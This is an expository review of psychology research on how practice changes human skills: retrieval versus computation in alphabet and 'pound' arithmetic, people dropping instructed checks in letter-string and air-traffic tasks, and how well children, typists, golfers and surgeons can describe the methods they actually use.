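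The test has a gap, though. Counting from A to F uses the links between those letters, and someone who has done it hundreds of times may have become very quick at it without becoming any quicker between K and P. Faster counting of that kind wouldn't have carried over either. The flat line is better evidence for retrieval, because a count that costs almost no time is hard to believe in. (Thevenot and Barrouillet defend something close to it for ordinary addition, so not everyone finds it incredible.)

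If automatic answers depend only on memory, people shouldn't need weeks of practice, or even the method, to produce them. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) found that people with only a few equations to learn could answer automatically within a single session, and that learning the answers by rote worked too. Someone who had learned by rote would look like an expert who had stopped counting, although she had never counted to get those answers.

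Logan also tested whether traces stay separate. He showed people the same strings of letters many times. Some always judged whether a string was a word, while others alternated between judging that and judging whether it was pronounceable. Among people who first judged whether strings were words, those who alternated gained less speed from repetition. Yet they judged how often each string had appeared as accurately as those who had always answered the same question. Logan argued that some rival theories combine the conflicting answers into a single memory strength, where they should have cancelled each other out. He conceded that a theory with both a strength and separate traces could also explain the result.

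In the alphabet experiment, a single learning curve didn't fit the results for equations with 5. After about 24 presentations, people began to improve faster. Several participants said they had deliberately memorised those equations because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried the task himself, remembering E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. Fitting separate curves before and after that point reduced the typical error of the fit from 206 to 90 milliseconds for true equations. Logan treated this as a change from a poor way of remembering to a better one.

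### Steps or memory, but not both

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, thought such irregularities revealed a competition between the taught method and memory. In his theory, the first step of the method competes with direct recall of the answer at the start of each trial, and the loser stops before it produces anything. Rickard reasons that each step is itself an act of recall, since a person has to retrieve 13 to subtract 4 from 17, and he assumes that nobody can complete two retrievals at once.

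He also replaces the separate traces with a single link between the problem and its answer, which grows stronger with practice. While a learner is using the steps, each trial strengthens both the steps and the link. Once the link is strong enough to win the competition, the learner switches to recalling the answer, and from then on only the link gets stronger. In his simulation of one typical problem, the program used the steps for 39 trials and recalled the answer on every trial after that.

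Rickard tested this with an invented operation he called pound arithmetic. To solve 4 # 17, people subtract 4 from 17 to get 13, add 1 to get 14, and add 14 to 17 to get 31. Other problems gave the answer but left out the second number, and had their own four-step method. Participants learned the methods from worked examples and then solved the same twelve problems 90 times over five sessions. On a third of the trials, they also reported whether they had used the taught method, recalled the answer or done something else.

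Eighteen of the nineteen people who finished switched from the steps to memory. By about the 60th round they reported recalling the answer on nearly every trial, and few had ever reported using anything except the steps or recall. On 90 of their 216 problems, they used the steps every time up to some trial and never again. On most of the others, they went back and forth only briefly.

When Rickard averaged all the trials together, both the mean and the standard deviation of the times departed from the power law, as he had predicted. He then used people's reports to estimate when they had switched from the steps to memory, and separated the trials accordingly. Each group of trials followed its own power law. Rickard's and Logan's theories both accounted for 94% of the variance, though Rickard's used nine adjustable parameters to Logan's five. But Rickard's fits lacked the systematic errors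 in Logan's. Also, 16 of the 18 people had a steeper exponent for the mean than for the standard deviation, whereas Logan had predicted that the two would be equal.

The nineteenth participant reported using the steps almost exclusively to the end. He began as one of the fastest and finished as the slowest of the nineteen. His times followed a smooth power law with no sign of a switch to remembering. He had become faster at the taught method, which the strict form of Logan's theory doesn't allow. His slow finish also supports the participants' reports, because we would expect it if he was still calculating while everyone else was remembering.

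Rickard then gave people new problems and reversed some of the old ones, so that 4 # 17 = ? became 4 # ? = 31. They mostly went back to calculating. Their error rates were 2.4% on the practised problems, 25.0% on the reversed ones and 28.4% on the new ones. This is stronger evidence for memory than the change of letters in Logan's experiment, because the steps were ordinary addition and subtraction, and people who had become good at them could have applied them to new numbers.

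Those error rates also raise doubt about whether the taught method stays intact. In their first session, while they were still learning the method, the participants had made errors on only 10.9% of problems. The comparison isn't fair, because they had the instruction sheet beside them then, and the test switched constantly between the two kinds of problem. Even so, people may get worse at a method within days after they stop using it. Logan's theory doesn't allow for such a decline, because it assumes that practice leaves the method unchanged.

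### Looking for the race

If people choose one strategy at a time, the spread of their times should show it. Suppose that someone uses the steps on a fraction p of trials. The variance of her times is

Variance = p × V_steps + (1 − p) × V_memory + p(1 − p) × (T_steps − T_memory)²

where V is the variance and T the average time for each strategy. The last term is zero when she always uses the steps and zero when she always uses memory. In between, it can be large. If the steps take 6 seconds and memory takes 1.5, this term alone gives a standard deviation of 2.25 seconds when she uses each half the time. Her times should therefore become more variable during the change and steadier afterwards, whereas Logan's theory leads us to expect a steady decline.

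*A CMPL alternative account of practice effects in numerosity judgment tasks* (1999) reports this rise and fall in data from an experiment by Thomas Palmeri, in which people judged how many items they saw. CMPL stands for component power laws, the name of Rickard's theory. For large numbers of items, the variance first increased with practice and then decreased. A race between the steps and memory could also produce some increase if the steps took a very regular time and memory an irregular one, so the result is stronger evidence against the existing versions of the race than against every possible version.

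Bajic and Rickard ran a more direct test in 2009, using a task that showed whether people had started the steps before answering from memory. If people tried to remember the answer and worked through the steps at the same time, at least one step should have appeared on about 86% of the trials they answered from memory. The results ruled that out. When people did begin the steps and then answered from memory, they had first paused for about 700 milliseconds, as they did when they completed the steps. The pause suggests that people try to remember first and begin the steps if nothing comes to mind.

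Tenison and Anderson (2016) also found evidence of sudden changes, without relying on what people say. They fitted a hidden Markov model to the times people took to solve arithmetic problems as they practised. The model assumes that each trial belongs to one of several unseen states and estimates when a person moved between them. They found three states, which matched their stages of computing, retrieving and responding automatically. People improved a little within each state, but most of the gain came when they moved to the next. A smooth average curve could therefore result from many sudden changes at different times.

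Averaging across people is a problem for both theories. Anglim's (2011) thesis on skill acquisition describes an analysis of many practice experiments by Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, who found that an exponential curve usually fitted individuals better than a power law did. They concluded that the power law came from combining people's data. If they are right, explaining the power law does little to support Logan's theory or Rickard's account of each strategy. Averages can also hide people who never change. In a repeat of an experiment on judging the number of items, the group results again showed a change from counting to automatic answers, but half of the participants never came to answer automatically, and a third showed no change at all.

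The evidence for remembered answers is strong when people practise a small set of problems many times, and Rickard's account of the switch fits it better than Logan's race model. Rickard didn't test whether memory holds separate traces or one stronger link, so that question is still open. Both theories assume that people start with a working method, but the students in the timetable experiments by Anderson and colleagues started with only an example.

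### When a remembered case competes with a known rule

In these experiments, remembering helped because the same problem always had the same answer. Remembering is more dangerous when a new case only looks like an old one. Logan's 1988 theory doesn't cover this, because it treats each memory trace as useful only for an identical problem. Logan notes that theories of how people categorize things rely on similarity, and that his own would need further assumptions to do the same.

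In the best-known test, published in 1991, Allen and Brooks asked people to sort drawings of invented animals into builders and diggers. They told participants at the start that an animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features, such as long legs, an angular body and spots. This rule always gave the right answer. The participants practised on a small set of animals and then classified new ones.

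Some of the new animals closely resembled a practised animal from the other group. Suppose a practised animal has long legs, spots and a rounded body. It has two of the three features, so it is a builder. A new animal that looks almost the same but lacks spots has only one feature, so it is a digger. People were slower and made more mistakes on animals like this than on new animals that resembled a practised member of the correct group. Resemblance to an old case affected their answers even though they knew a rule that would have given the right one.

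People's slower answers to misleading animals suggest that they were still using the rule to some extent. Someone who went by resemblance alone should answer just as quickly for a misleading animal as for a helpful one, since she would have no reason to hesitate over either. People may have applied the rule on every trial while the remembered animal biased them towards the other answer. Or they may have used the rule on some trials and memory on others, as in Rickard's theory. Their correct answers to misleading animals would then come mainly from the slower trials on which they used the rule, while their correct answers to helpful animals would include fast ones from memory. Average times can't separate these possibilities, but in both cases people still used the rule, though it no longer fully determined their answers.

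Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about how widespread the effect is. Regehr and Brooks argued in 1993 that it depends on each animal looking distinctive and largely disappears when the drawings are assembled from standard, interchangeable parts. That would limit it to cases that people can easily recognise as individuals. In 2010, however, Hahn and colleagues found similarity effects with simple rules that were always right, even though the resemblance involved only features the rule didn't mention and paying attention to it could only make people's performance worse. They concluded that the effect is not a strategy and that people can't control it deliberately.

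That conclusion makes interference a more likely explanation than a decision to stop using the rule. It also makes these experiments a doubtful example of drift, because drift requires the steps to change during practice. Participants might have applied the rule carefully at first and come to rely on resemblance later, or remembered animals might have influenced them from the first few trials. An experimenter would have to insert misleading animals throughout practice and follow each person's errors from the beginning to tell these possibilities apart.

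## How people come to skip instructed steps

Practice can also reduce how much of a problem people look at. In *The Role of Information Reduction in Skill Acquisition*, Haider and Frensch (1996) proposed that people learn which parts of a task matter and then attend only to those, which they called *information reduction*. This differs from recalling an answer, because a person who remembers that 4, 8 and 3 make 15 has still looked at all three digits. With information reduction, a clerk told to check every line of an invoice may end up checking only the total if every mistake she finds in her first year is there.

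### Checking strings of letters

Haider and Frensch asked people to check whether strings such as M [4] R S T followed the alphabet. The digit gives the number of letters to leave out. This string is correct because leaving out N, O, P and Q after M leads to R, S and T. M [4] S T U would be wrong, because five letters are missing after the M. Participants were supposed to check the whole string, but the experimenters put mistakes only in the opening *triplet* (a letter, a digit and another letter), so anyone who ignored the rest would still get every answer right.

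The strings varied in length. Someone who checks every letter takes longer over a longer string, while someone who checks only the triplet does not. An experimenter can therefore estimate the time people spend on the extra letters by subtraction:

time on extra letters = time for strings with extra letters − time for triplets alone

In three experiments, Haider and Frensch found that people gradually limited themselves to the triplet. These people learned mostly about the layout of the strings, not about particular letters.

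As with adults' addition times, a smaller difference could mean that people had stopped reading the extra letters or only that they read them faster. To find out which, Haider and Frensch (1999), in *Eye movement during skill acquisition*, recorded where people looked. They concluded that people ignore the extra letters by not looking at them, rather than by reading them and giving them no thought. In another experiment, they varied the position of the triplet. People skipped just as much wherever it was, and keeping it in the same place made only a slight difference.

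In *Once and for all*, Gaschler, Marewski and Frensch (2015) tracked people's eye movements from trial to trial. They used strings such as C D E F G 4 L, with the extra letters first, so that someone reading from left to right had to jump over them to reach the triplet. The characters were about five centimetres apart on the screen, which made it easy to tell which one a person was looking at. The researchers warned people in the instructions that a mistake could be anywhere in the string, and some of the examples and warm-up strings had mistakes among the extra letters.

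The analysis covered sixteen students. In the first block of about a hundred strings, they almost always looked first at the extra letters. In later blocks, the same students often looked straight at the triplet and answered without checking the extra letters.

In the fifth block, the experimenters put mistakes among the extra letters without telling the students, and turned off the error tone for those strings. Eleven of the sixteen students missed more than 90% of these mistakes, although the group's average error rate was only 7.6%. People who had merely become quick at reading the extra letters would have caught most of the mistakes.

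### One string at a time, or all at once

Psychologists disagree about how people come to skip instructed steps. In Logan's theory, practice adds memories of particular problems, so any change of method should come first for the problems a person has met most often. Someone might stop reading the C D E F in a familiar string but still read the extra letters in a new one. On the other view, a person notices something true of all the strings, decides to rely on it, and from then on skips the extra letters in every string. Haider and Frensch (1997), in *Learning-Mechanisms in Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, argued that most theories wrongly treated skill learning as continuous and driven only by the practice material.

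Gaschler and colleagues tested the two accounts by showing some strings more often than others. A third of the strings came up three times in each block and another third came up once. The rest were newcomers that appeared in only two blocks. By the end of the fourth block, a student had seen each frequent string twelve times and each infrequent one four times. The time spent looking at each extra letter might follow the usual power law:

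T = A + B × N^(−C)

Here A is the level at which the time settles, B is how far it falls and C is how fast it falls. The two accounts differ over N, which should be the number of times people have seen a given string if they learn string by string, or their total number of trials if they learn something general.

Counting all trials fit the data better than counting string by string for fourteen of the sixteen students. The average difference was small, with a typical error of 107 milliseconds against 113. It was much larger for new strings, at 106 against 139, because the string-by-string version wrongly predicted that students would go back to reading the extra letters in them.

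The same students did handle each triplet separately. They answered frequent strings faster and looked at the triplets in those strings less often. A student given C D E F G 4 L might therefore remember from earlier trials that G 4 L is correct, as Logan's theory predicts, and skip C D E F because she skips that part of every string. Both changes are drift, but only remembering the triplet depends on how often she has seen the string.

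Gaschler and colleagues also asked whether people stopped looking gradually or suddenly. They compared the power law with a simple step:

T = A₁ before trial s, and T = A₂ from trial s onwards

When both formulas had three adjustable numbers, the step formula fitted better than the other for eleven of the sixteen students, but its overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance. It did clearly better when the experimenters fitted both formulas to one string and used them to predict the same student's looking times on another.

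The best-fitting step came at about the 250th of 426 trials on average, but the point varied widely between students. For any one student, the steps for frequent, infrequent and new strings tended to come close together. Many steps came late, which is a problem for the power law because it predicts the largest gains at the start of practice. But not everyone changed abruptly, and students kept looking more at the extra letters nearest the triplet than at the others. The gradual change that Haider and Frensch reported in 1996 may partly reflect averaging over people who switched at different times.

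Gaschler and colleagues designed their second experiment to rule out the possibility that students had only learned where on the screen to look, which would carry over to new strings without any decision. Each display showed between one and twelve copies of a letter, scattered at random. The 21 students had to count them and report whether the number was odd or even by pressing that letter's key once or twice. Numbers above four were always even for half of the students and always odd for the others. A student who noticed this could stop counting large groups, but there was no particular place to look.

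Four students never took the shortcut, and three seemed to be using it from the first block. Among the rest, the time for each additional letter dropped by an average of 219 milliseconds in the block where it first fell below 50 milliseconds. This figure probably makes the change look more sudden than it was, because picking the block in which someone crosses a threshold tends to select a large drop. Most students changed in the same block for the most common letter, a less common one and letters they had never seen before. When the experimenters later broke the pattern, 12 of the 21 students gave the old answer on at least 90% of the displays where it was now wrong.

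These results are strong evidence against the idea that people learn to skip separately for each item. They are weaker evidence that people decide to skip, because an automatic process could also produce them. It could build a rule such as "start with the digit" that doesn't depend on particular letters and so applies to every string, including new ones. Such a rule could also take over quickly, as compiled rules do in ACT-R once they begin to fire. To show that people decide to skip, an experimenter has to change their reasons for skipping and see whether the skipping changes too.

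### Is skipping voluntary?

In *Information reduction during skill acquisition*, Haider and Frensch (1999) asked some people to aim for speed throughout, others to aim for accuracy throughout, and the rest to switch from one aim to the other halfway. The instructions affected how much people skipped, and Haider and Frensch concluded that skipping is at least partly under voluntary control. People who had lost the ability to check the whole string could not have adjusted their skipping to the instructions.

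People are less likely to skip steps when skipping causes more errors, but some still do. Gaschler and Frensch (2009), in *When vaccinating against information reduction works and when it does not work*, looked for ways to design a task so that people would keep checking all of it. They found that people skipped across all items even when this caused many errors. More frequent mistakes in the extra letters mainly reduced the number of people who skipped. Those who skipped did so on all later trials, while the others kept checking everything. We would expect this all-or-nothing pattern if people decided to skip, though a general habit that only some people acquire would look similar.

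*Transferring control demands across incidental learning tasks* (2014) reports an experiment on whether a decision to skip instructed steps carries over to an unrelated task. Students first checked letter strings, with the usual instruction to check all of each string. For 32 students, the extra letters never contained a mistake. For another 32, they contained one on a quarter of the trials, and an error tone sounded if the student missed it. The two groups performed alike until the second group met its first mistakes in the extra letters. After that, longer strings slowed the second group more, which suggests that they were still checking the extra letters.

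Both groups then saw clouds of coloured dots and had to press the key for the most common colour. Another 36 students did only this task. The colours followed a fixed cycle of six that the instructions didn't mention, so a student who learned the cycle could press the keys from memory. To detect this, the experimenters occasionally showed a cloud with equal numbers of all six colours. A student who was judging the dots could only guess, and would match the cycle about one time in six. Fourteen of the 32 students who had been able to skip letters safely followed the cycle on more than four of these clouds in a row. Only six students in each of the other two groups did so.

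The two tasks had no letters, colours or responses in common, so the students probably carried over an expectation about whether shortcuts are safe. The three groups also recalled about the same amount of the cycle, so the letter task seems to have changed the students' willingness to use the shortcut more than their ability to find it. The recall test was rough, though, because it came after a block in which the experimenters had deliberately disrupted the cycle. The students who had done only the colour task fell between the other two groups on some measures and did not differ reliably from either, so it is also unclear whether safe skipping made students bolder or unsafe skipping made them more careful.

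People can also know a shortcut and choose not to use it. *Transferring control demands across incidental learning tasks* describes experiments by Touron and Hertzog in which people searched a display for items from a set. With practice, most of the older participants had memorised the set well enough to answer from memory, but they kept searching as instructed. Some participants said they cared more about accuracy than speed.

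"Voluntary" seems broadly the right word for this kind of drift, in that people can take up the shortcut or leave it and their reasons make a difference. But they don't necessarily decide afresh on each trial. The students who missed nearly all the mistakes in the fifth block had presumably decided earlier, and once they had stopped looking at the extra letters they couldn't see that the strings had changed. Other drift may not be voluntary. Gaschler and colleagues cite other kinds of task in which people changed their method without being aware of it, and some of the children in Siegler's study used a shortcut before they could report it.

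Being in an experiment may also encourage people to skip steps. Students often suspect that the instructions leave something out, and they lose nothing if they guess wrong. In this experiment, they also had to answer as fast as they could while keeping errors below 10%. A student who skips letters that never contain mistakes disobeys the instruction to check them, but answers quickly with few errors.

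### Skipping checks in air traffic control

People can leave out many more steps in the air traffic game that Taatgen and Lee modelled. Players start with 61 pages of instructions, which end with six rules. A player who followed them all would check the wind, the condition of the runways, the type of plane and its fuel before each landing.

Lee and Anderson (1997), in *Learning to Act*, first studied this game through the timing of key presses. Their ACT-R program began by testing each plane and runway against the rules it had been given. This predicts a long pause before the player starts moving towards a plane and another before she starts moving towards a runway. After one landing, the program built a rule that went directly to a plane on the lowest level and an open runway, so both pauses became much shorter.

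People's pauses on their first trial were much like the program's, except that people also paused for some time before selecting the plane. Lee and Anderson suggested that some players were already choosing a runway at that point. But key presses can't show whether a practised player makes all the same checks more quickly or has stopped making some of them.

Lee and Anderson (2001), in *Does learning a complex task have to be complex?*, used eye movements to break the learning of the air traffic game into small parts. Anderson gives a reason for doing this in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*. Psychologists measure effects that last tens of milliseconds, while useful learning takes tens of hours, and it isn't obvious how the small effects add up to the learning. According to Gaschler and colleagues, Lee and Anderson traced much of the improvement in the game to players spending less time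 looking at parts of the screen they didn't need. Players stopped checking the queue, for example, or the weather. Lee and Anderson thought that this time fell continuously along a power law, although they also gave examples of sudden drops. Gaschler and colleagues tested whether the decline was continuous by comparing the power law with a step.

The weather in the game changes only about every 30 seconds, and a message on the screen announces each change. A new plane joins the queue about every seven seconds, so a player who lands planes as fast as they arrive would land about four between changes, and for three of them she would learn nothing by checking the weather again. If she reads the messages, she can stop checking before each landing and lose nothing. If she is busy and misses one, she will keep landing planes as if the wind had not changed, but the penalty for that is small compared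 with the points for a landing.

### Trained workers and drivers

Outside the laboratory, drivers and experienced air traffic controllers also seem to save effort by ignoring information they don't need. Gaschler and colleagues cite as evidence a 1999 study of controllers by Niessen, Eyferth and Bierwagen and a 2002 study of drivers by Underwood, Crundall and Chapman.

Comparisons between experienced people and beginners usually don't show whether the experienced people ever followed the taught routine. A driver who checks her mirrors less often than a learner may have stopped doing what her instructor taught her, may have learned when a mirror is worth checking, or may never have checked them as often as the instructor wanted. Telling these apart would require following the same drivers from their first lessons, just as the eye tracker recorded the students from their first string.

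Gaschler and colleagues also mention eye-tracking research by Vu and others, which suggests that people ignore the privacy information on every shopping website, even on their first visit. This looks like the all-at-once skipping of letters, but it may not be drift, since many shoppers have probably never read privacy information.

Some people skip a step knowingly, as the shopper does when she clicks to accept a shop's conditions without opening them. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason calls deliberate departures from a required practice violations and distinguishes them from errors. A nurse who has stopped reading the label on a familiar bottle may believe that she still reads it, while another may know that she skips it when the ward is busy. An observer would see the same missing step in both cases.

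Haider and Frensch's method of asking for accuracy instead of speed can help distinguish a nurse who chooses not to read labels from one who doesn't realise she has stopped. If a nurse immediately starts reading them again, she could still do the step and had, at least in some sense, been choosing to leave it out. She needs a reason to follow the rule, or a less busy ward. If a nurse instead says she is reading the labels but an eye tracker shows that she isn't, she has stopped without realising it. A reminder of the rule is unlikely to help her, because she thinks she is already following it.

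The students in the letter experiments were more like the second nurse. Most could state the regularity when the experimenters asked afterwards, so they probably knew they were no longer checking everything. Information reduction is therefore good evidence that people drop instructed steps, but weaker evidence that they do so while sincerely describing the old method.

### When a skipped check matters

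Dropping a check is an improvement if the check never finds anything or only repeats what the person will learn anyway. The students who skipped the extra letters during the four practice blocks saved time and lost no accuracy. In the fifth block the strings changed, and these students made a run of errors because they kept skipping the extra letters.

Most real checks find something occasionally. Suppose a check costs c each time, finds a problem with probability p, and prevents a loss L when it does. On average, it pays to skip the check only if

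p × L < c

If a check takes two seconds and finds a problem once in a thousand times, a person spends about 33 minutes checking for each problem she finds. If a missed problem means five minutes of extra work, she is better off skipping the check. If it means a collision, she should keep checking, even though 999 out of a thousand checks will seem like a waste of time.

People who practise a check learn far more about the time it takes (c) than about the expected loss from skipping it (p × L). They feel the two seconds every time, but they may never meet the problem. If it turns up once in a thousand times, the chance of not seeing it in 500 checks is 0.999^500, or about 61%. So most people who had done the check 500 times would have found nothing, just like someone whose check really was useless.

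The students who kept checking in the 2014 experiment could learn much more easily that checking mattered. When a quarter of strings have a mistake in the extra letters, the chance of seeing none in twenty strings is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, and a tone sounded when the students missed one. Their caution shows that people respond to consequences they can see. A driver or controller who stops checking for a rare problem gets no such warning, because the check was how she would have found out about the problem.

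## What skilled people can still say about how they do it

Suppose a student asks the nurse who has stopped reading labels how to give a drug. The nurse may recite the procedure she was taught, including reading the label. She may find it hard to say what she does and have to pick up a bottle to find out. Or she may admit that she hasn't read the label on a familiar bottle for years. Only the first answer describes the old procedure instead of the one she now uses. Compilation would allow any of these answers, because it leaves the original facts in memory but doesn't update them.

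### Why some steps leave nothing to report

In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a way to tell when researchers can trust people's descriptions of how they do a task. According to their account, which they later expanded in the book *Protocol Analysis*, people can report only what passes through working memory. They can say it aloud while they have it in mind, or recall some of it soon afterwards.

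A beginner adding the column 4, 8, 3 can report the 12 she has in mind before she adds the 3. Once practice has merged her rules for the separate steps, she no longer has the 12 in mind and can't report it. If someone then asks how she got 15, she has to work out an answer from other things she knows, most obviously the rule she learned at school. She would be sincerely explaining column addition rather than remembering what she had just done.

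The same account explains why people can sometimes notice that their method has changed. In Rickard's pound arithmetic, someone who calculates 4 # 17 has 13 and then 14 in mind before reaching 31. Someone who remembers the answer has neither number in mind, so people should be able to say which method they used if the experimenter asks at once. Rickard's participants apparently could, because their reports agreed with their solution times. This agreement is the best evidence that people can update their account when their method changes.

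How the researcher asks also matters. Ericsson and Simon distinguished between saying words that are already in mind, putting something like an image into words, and explaining what one is doing. Explaining makes people look for information they wouldn't otherwise have used, so it can change the thinking the researcher wanted to observe. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson's *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* cites a 2011 review by Fox, Ericsson and Best, which found that people who simply thought aloud took longer but were about as accurate as people who worked in silence, whereas explaining changed how people performed.

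### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

The clearest case of people describing a method they no longer use comes from children solving problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or notice that the fives cancel and say 18. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, followed second graders as they went from calculating to using the shortcut, and asked them after each problem how they had solved it.

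The children's speed showed which method they had used. Siegler explains in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (2006) that the experimenters considered an answer within 4 seconds too fast for a child of this age to have added and subtracted. In a chapter of Kail's *Advances in Child Development and Behavior* (2005), Siegler and Roberto Araya report that the children took either at most 4 seconds or at least 8 seconds on 92% of the problems, with about equal numbers in the two groups. The experimenters could also see or hear the child working on 80% of the trials they classed as calculation. They counted an answer as an unconscious use of the shortcut if the child gave it within 4 seconds, showed no sign of working and said that she had added and subtracted.

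The experimenters tested 39 German children and continued with the 31 who had not used the shortcut in the first session. These children had seven more weekly sessions. In four of them, one group worked only on problems where the shortcut applied, while the other had an equal mix of those and problems such as 18 + 5 − 7, where they had to calculate.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they ever reported it, saying instead that they had calculated the answer. Their speed changed abruptly. They averaged 12 seconds per problem on the three problems before their first unreported shortcut, and less than 3 seconds on the problem where they used it. (An unreported shortcut had to take 4 seconds or less by definition, but children who were gradually speeding up would not have averaged 12 seconds just beforehand.) 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five trials of first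 using it.

These children meet all three conditions for a procedure that has changed while its explanation has not. They could describe the calculation, had recently done it, and kept describing it for a few problems after they stopped using it. Most of them described the shortcut a few problems later, so they didn't lack the words for it.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the unreported shortcuts, because they would then have been more scattered. In the group that worked only on shortcut problems, children used the shortcut without reporting it on 80% of the last three trials before they first reported it, but on only 9% of trials overall.

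Some children may have known about the shortcut and kept quiet because they thought they were supposed to calculate, and this is harder to rule out. Answer times can't distinguish a child who doesn't know what she did from one who doesn't want to say. As a working definition, Siegler and Araya call a method "unconscious" if the person using it can't put it into words, and they acknowledge that this definition has limits.

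The children's reports may also have been partly true. Siegler and Araya wrote a computer program to imitate the children, and it produced the unreported shortcut by starting to calculate and then stopping when it detected the matching numbers. With practice, it stopped earlier. A child who said she had added might therefore have started adding before she used the shortcut.

The program can describe a method only when the number of times it has used the method, multiplied by the average time the method takes, exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 10, a calculation that takes 12 seconds would pass it on the first use, and a shortcut that takes 3 seconds would pass it on the fourth. Siegler and Araya included this rule to reproduce the delay in the children's reports, so the delay isn't independent evidence for the rule. But the rule also implies that people should be slower to report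 quick shortcuts than slow ones, which others could test.

The new method was also less settled than the quick change in the children's reports suggests. Children in the group that worked only on shortcut problems came back a week after first reporting the shortcut, and fewer than 35% used it on each of the first four problems. By the end of that session, more than 90% were using it again.

### Typists who can't fill in a keyboard

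Skilled typists are better at hitting the right key than at saying where it is. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013), typists had 80 seconds to write the letters on a blank keyboard, and on average they put about 15 of the 26 (57%) in the right place. When the experimenters asked about one key at a time, they got 79% right. In ordinary typing they hit the right key 94% of the time.

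According to Vanderbilt University (2013), where Snyder and Logan did this research, beginners don't seem to learn the key positions as facts, so the typists may never have had such facts to forget. If so, typing doesn't fit well with Anderson's theory, in which a skill starts from facts that the learner can state. But a beginner who hunts for each letter can see where the key is, so she may never need to remember it.

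Typists can use their hands to find out some of what they can't state. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), Liu, Crump and Logan asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter's key to another's. Typists who had to imagine the keyboard made larger errors and took longer than those who could look at it. They also did worse than typists who typed the two letters before answering.

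Logan and Crump had shown in 2009 that typists also find it hard to keep track of which hand types a letter. They told skilled typists to type only the letters in a word that one particular hand would normally type. The typists became much slower and less accurate. This didn't happen when colours marked the same letters, so the difficulty didn't come from leaving letters out. Logan and Crump concluded that the typists had slowed down to monitor what their hands were doing.

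These experiments show how little typists can say about their typing, but not that they have departed from a taught method. A typing course teaches which finger to use for each key, and a typist could follow this exactly and still be unable to label the keys on a blank keyboard. A self-taught typist would have no taught method to depart from.

### What golfers remember about a putt

Psychologists who study golf disagree about how much skilled people can report. In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers to describe in writing how to putt in general and how they had made their most recent putt. The experts described putting in general more fully than the novices, but described their most recent putt in less detail. For that putt, the novices listed about two more steps to do with mechanics than the experts did, such as where they put their hands on the club. Ericsson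 and Simon's account would predict the experts' poorer recall if the experts' movements no longer passed through working memory.

Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002) tested this explanation in *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*. They had golfers listen for particular words while putting. Experienced golfers putted as accurately as they did without this task, and they later recognised more of the words than novices did, so putting seems not to have taken all their attention. When they had to use an oddly shaped putter, they could again remember individual putts, so evidently they could still report their movements when they had to pay attention to them.

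Arsal and colleagues object to how Beilock and Carr collected the descriptions. Beilock and Carr had told the golfers to describe the putt so that a friend could repeat it, which calls for an explanation rather than a report of their thoughts. The golfers also wrote their answers after the putt, and the experts could have filled in details from their general knowledge of golf. The golfers had already made at least 70 putts, so they may have had little left to think about.

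Arsal and colleagues instead asked 52 students to think aloud while putting from about one and two metres. The more skilled group had an average handicap of about 4, and the less skilled group about 23. The skilled golfers reported 6.0 relevant thoughts per putt and the less skilled golfers 4.1. If experts putted without thinking, they should have reported fewer. Some of the extra thoughts were about strategy, such as the distance and how hard to hit the ball. The skilled golfers reported about 1.5 of these per putt, and the others 0.7. Both groups reported less than one thought per putt about mechanics, and they did not reliably differ.

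The experiment is good evidence that skilled golfers think about their putts and can say what they are thinking, but weaker evidence that they can report how they control the club, because they seldom mentioned it. The less skilled golfers had nearly six years' experience on average, so the experiment didn't compare experts with beginners. The skilled golfers also spent longer on each putt, 22 seconds against 18, which gave them more time to talk.

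The way people are asked about their thoughts can affect how many they report. According to Arsal and colleagues, Toner and Moran let 18 expert golfers make ten putts in silence and then asked for any thoughts they had been aware of. The golfers reported only 39 thoughts in total, about two each. Arsal's skilled golfers, who spoke while putting, reported about three times as many for every putt. Some of this difference could come from the instructions or the putts, but it suggests that people soon forget thoughts they could have reported at the time.

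Describing a skill can also make people temporarily worse at it. In *Overthinking Skilled Motor Performance* (2008), Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked 80 golfers to practise a 183-centimetre putt until they made three in a row. The golfers then spent five minutes either describing what they remembered of their putting or doing an unrelated verbal task, and tried to make three in a row again. The higher-skilled golfers needed twice as many attempts if they had described their putting, according to the University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*. Describing it made no reliable difference to the less skilled golfers.

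One possible explanation is that recalling facts about a skill interferes with procedural knowledge. Another is that the golfers were still paying attention to their movements when they started putting again. Under either explanation, even an accurate description of a movement could interfere with making it.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Experts leave out a good deal even when they teach. In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 items that they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the three teachers omitted about half of the 27 actions on the list and nearly three-quarters of the five decisions.

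In later interviews, the same three surgeons described about 44% of the items without prompting and 66% with it. They therefore knew some of what they had left out of the lesson, but may have thought it too obvious to mention or not thought of it at the time. They may have been unable to state the rest without help, but the study can't establish this for particular items. The list may also be incomplete, because it came from interviews and would lack any step that no surgeon could put into words.

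A surgeon who omits a decision has given an incomplete account, but she may still use the method she describes. The study doesn't show what her teachers told her. They might have left out the same decision, in which case she learned it by watching or from experience and never had a stated rule for it.

### Asking the wrong question

David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that many claims of unconscious learning rely on inadequate tests. They proposed that a test of awareness must cover the knowledge people actually use (the information criterion) and be as sensitive to that knowledge as the performance itself is (the sensitivity criterion). If a test fails either criterion, people may seem unaware of something they could report if asked differently.

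Research on artificial grammars shows how a test can fail the information criterion. People study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, and can then judge better than chance whether new strings follow the rules, though they can't state them. Perruchet and Pacteau showed in 1990 that people could do much of this by knowing which letters had appeared next to each other, and that they could recognise those pairs. Their failure to state the rules therefore doesn't show that they learned unconsciously, because the experimenters had been asking about rules that people might not have been using.

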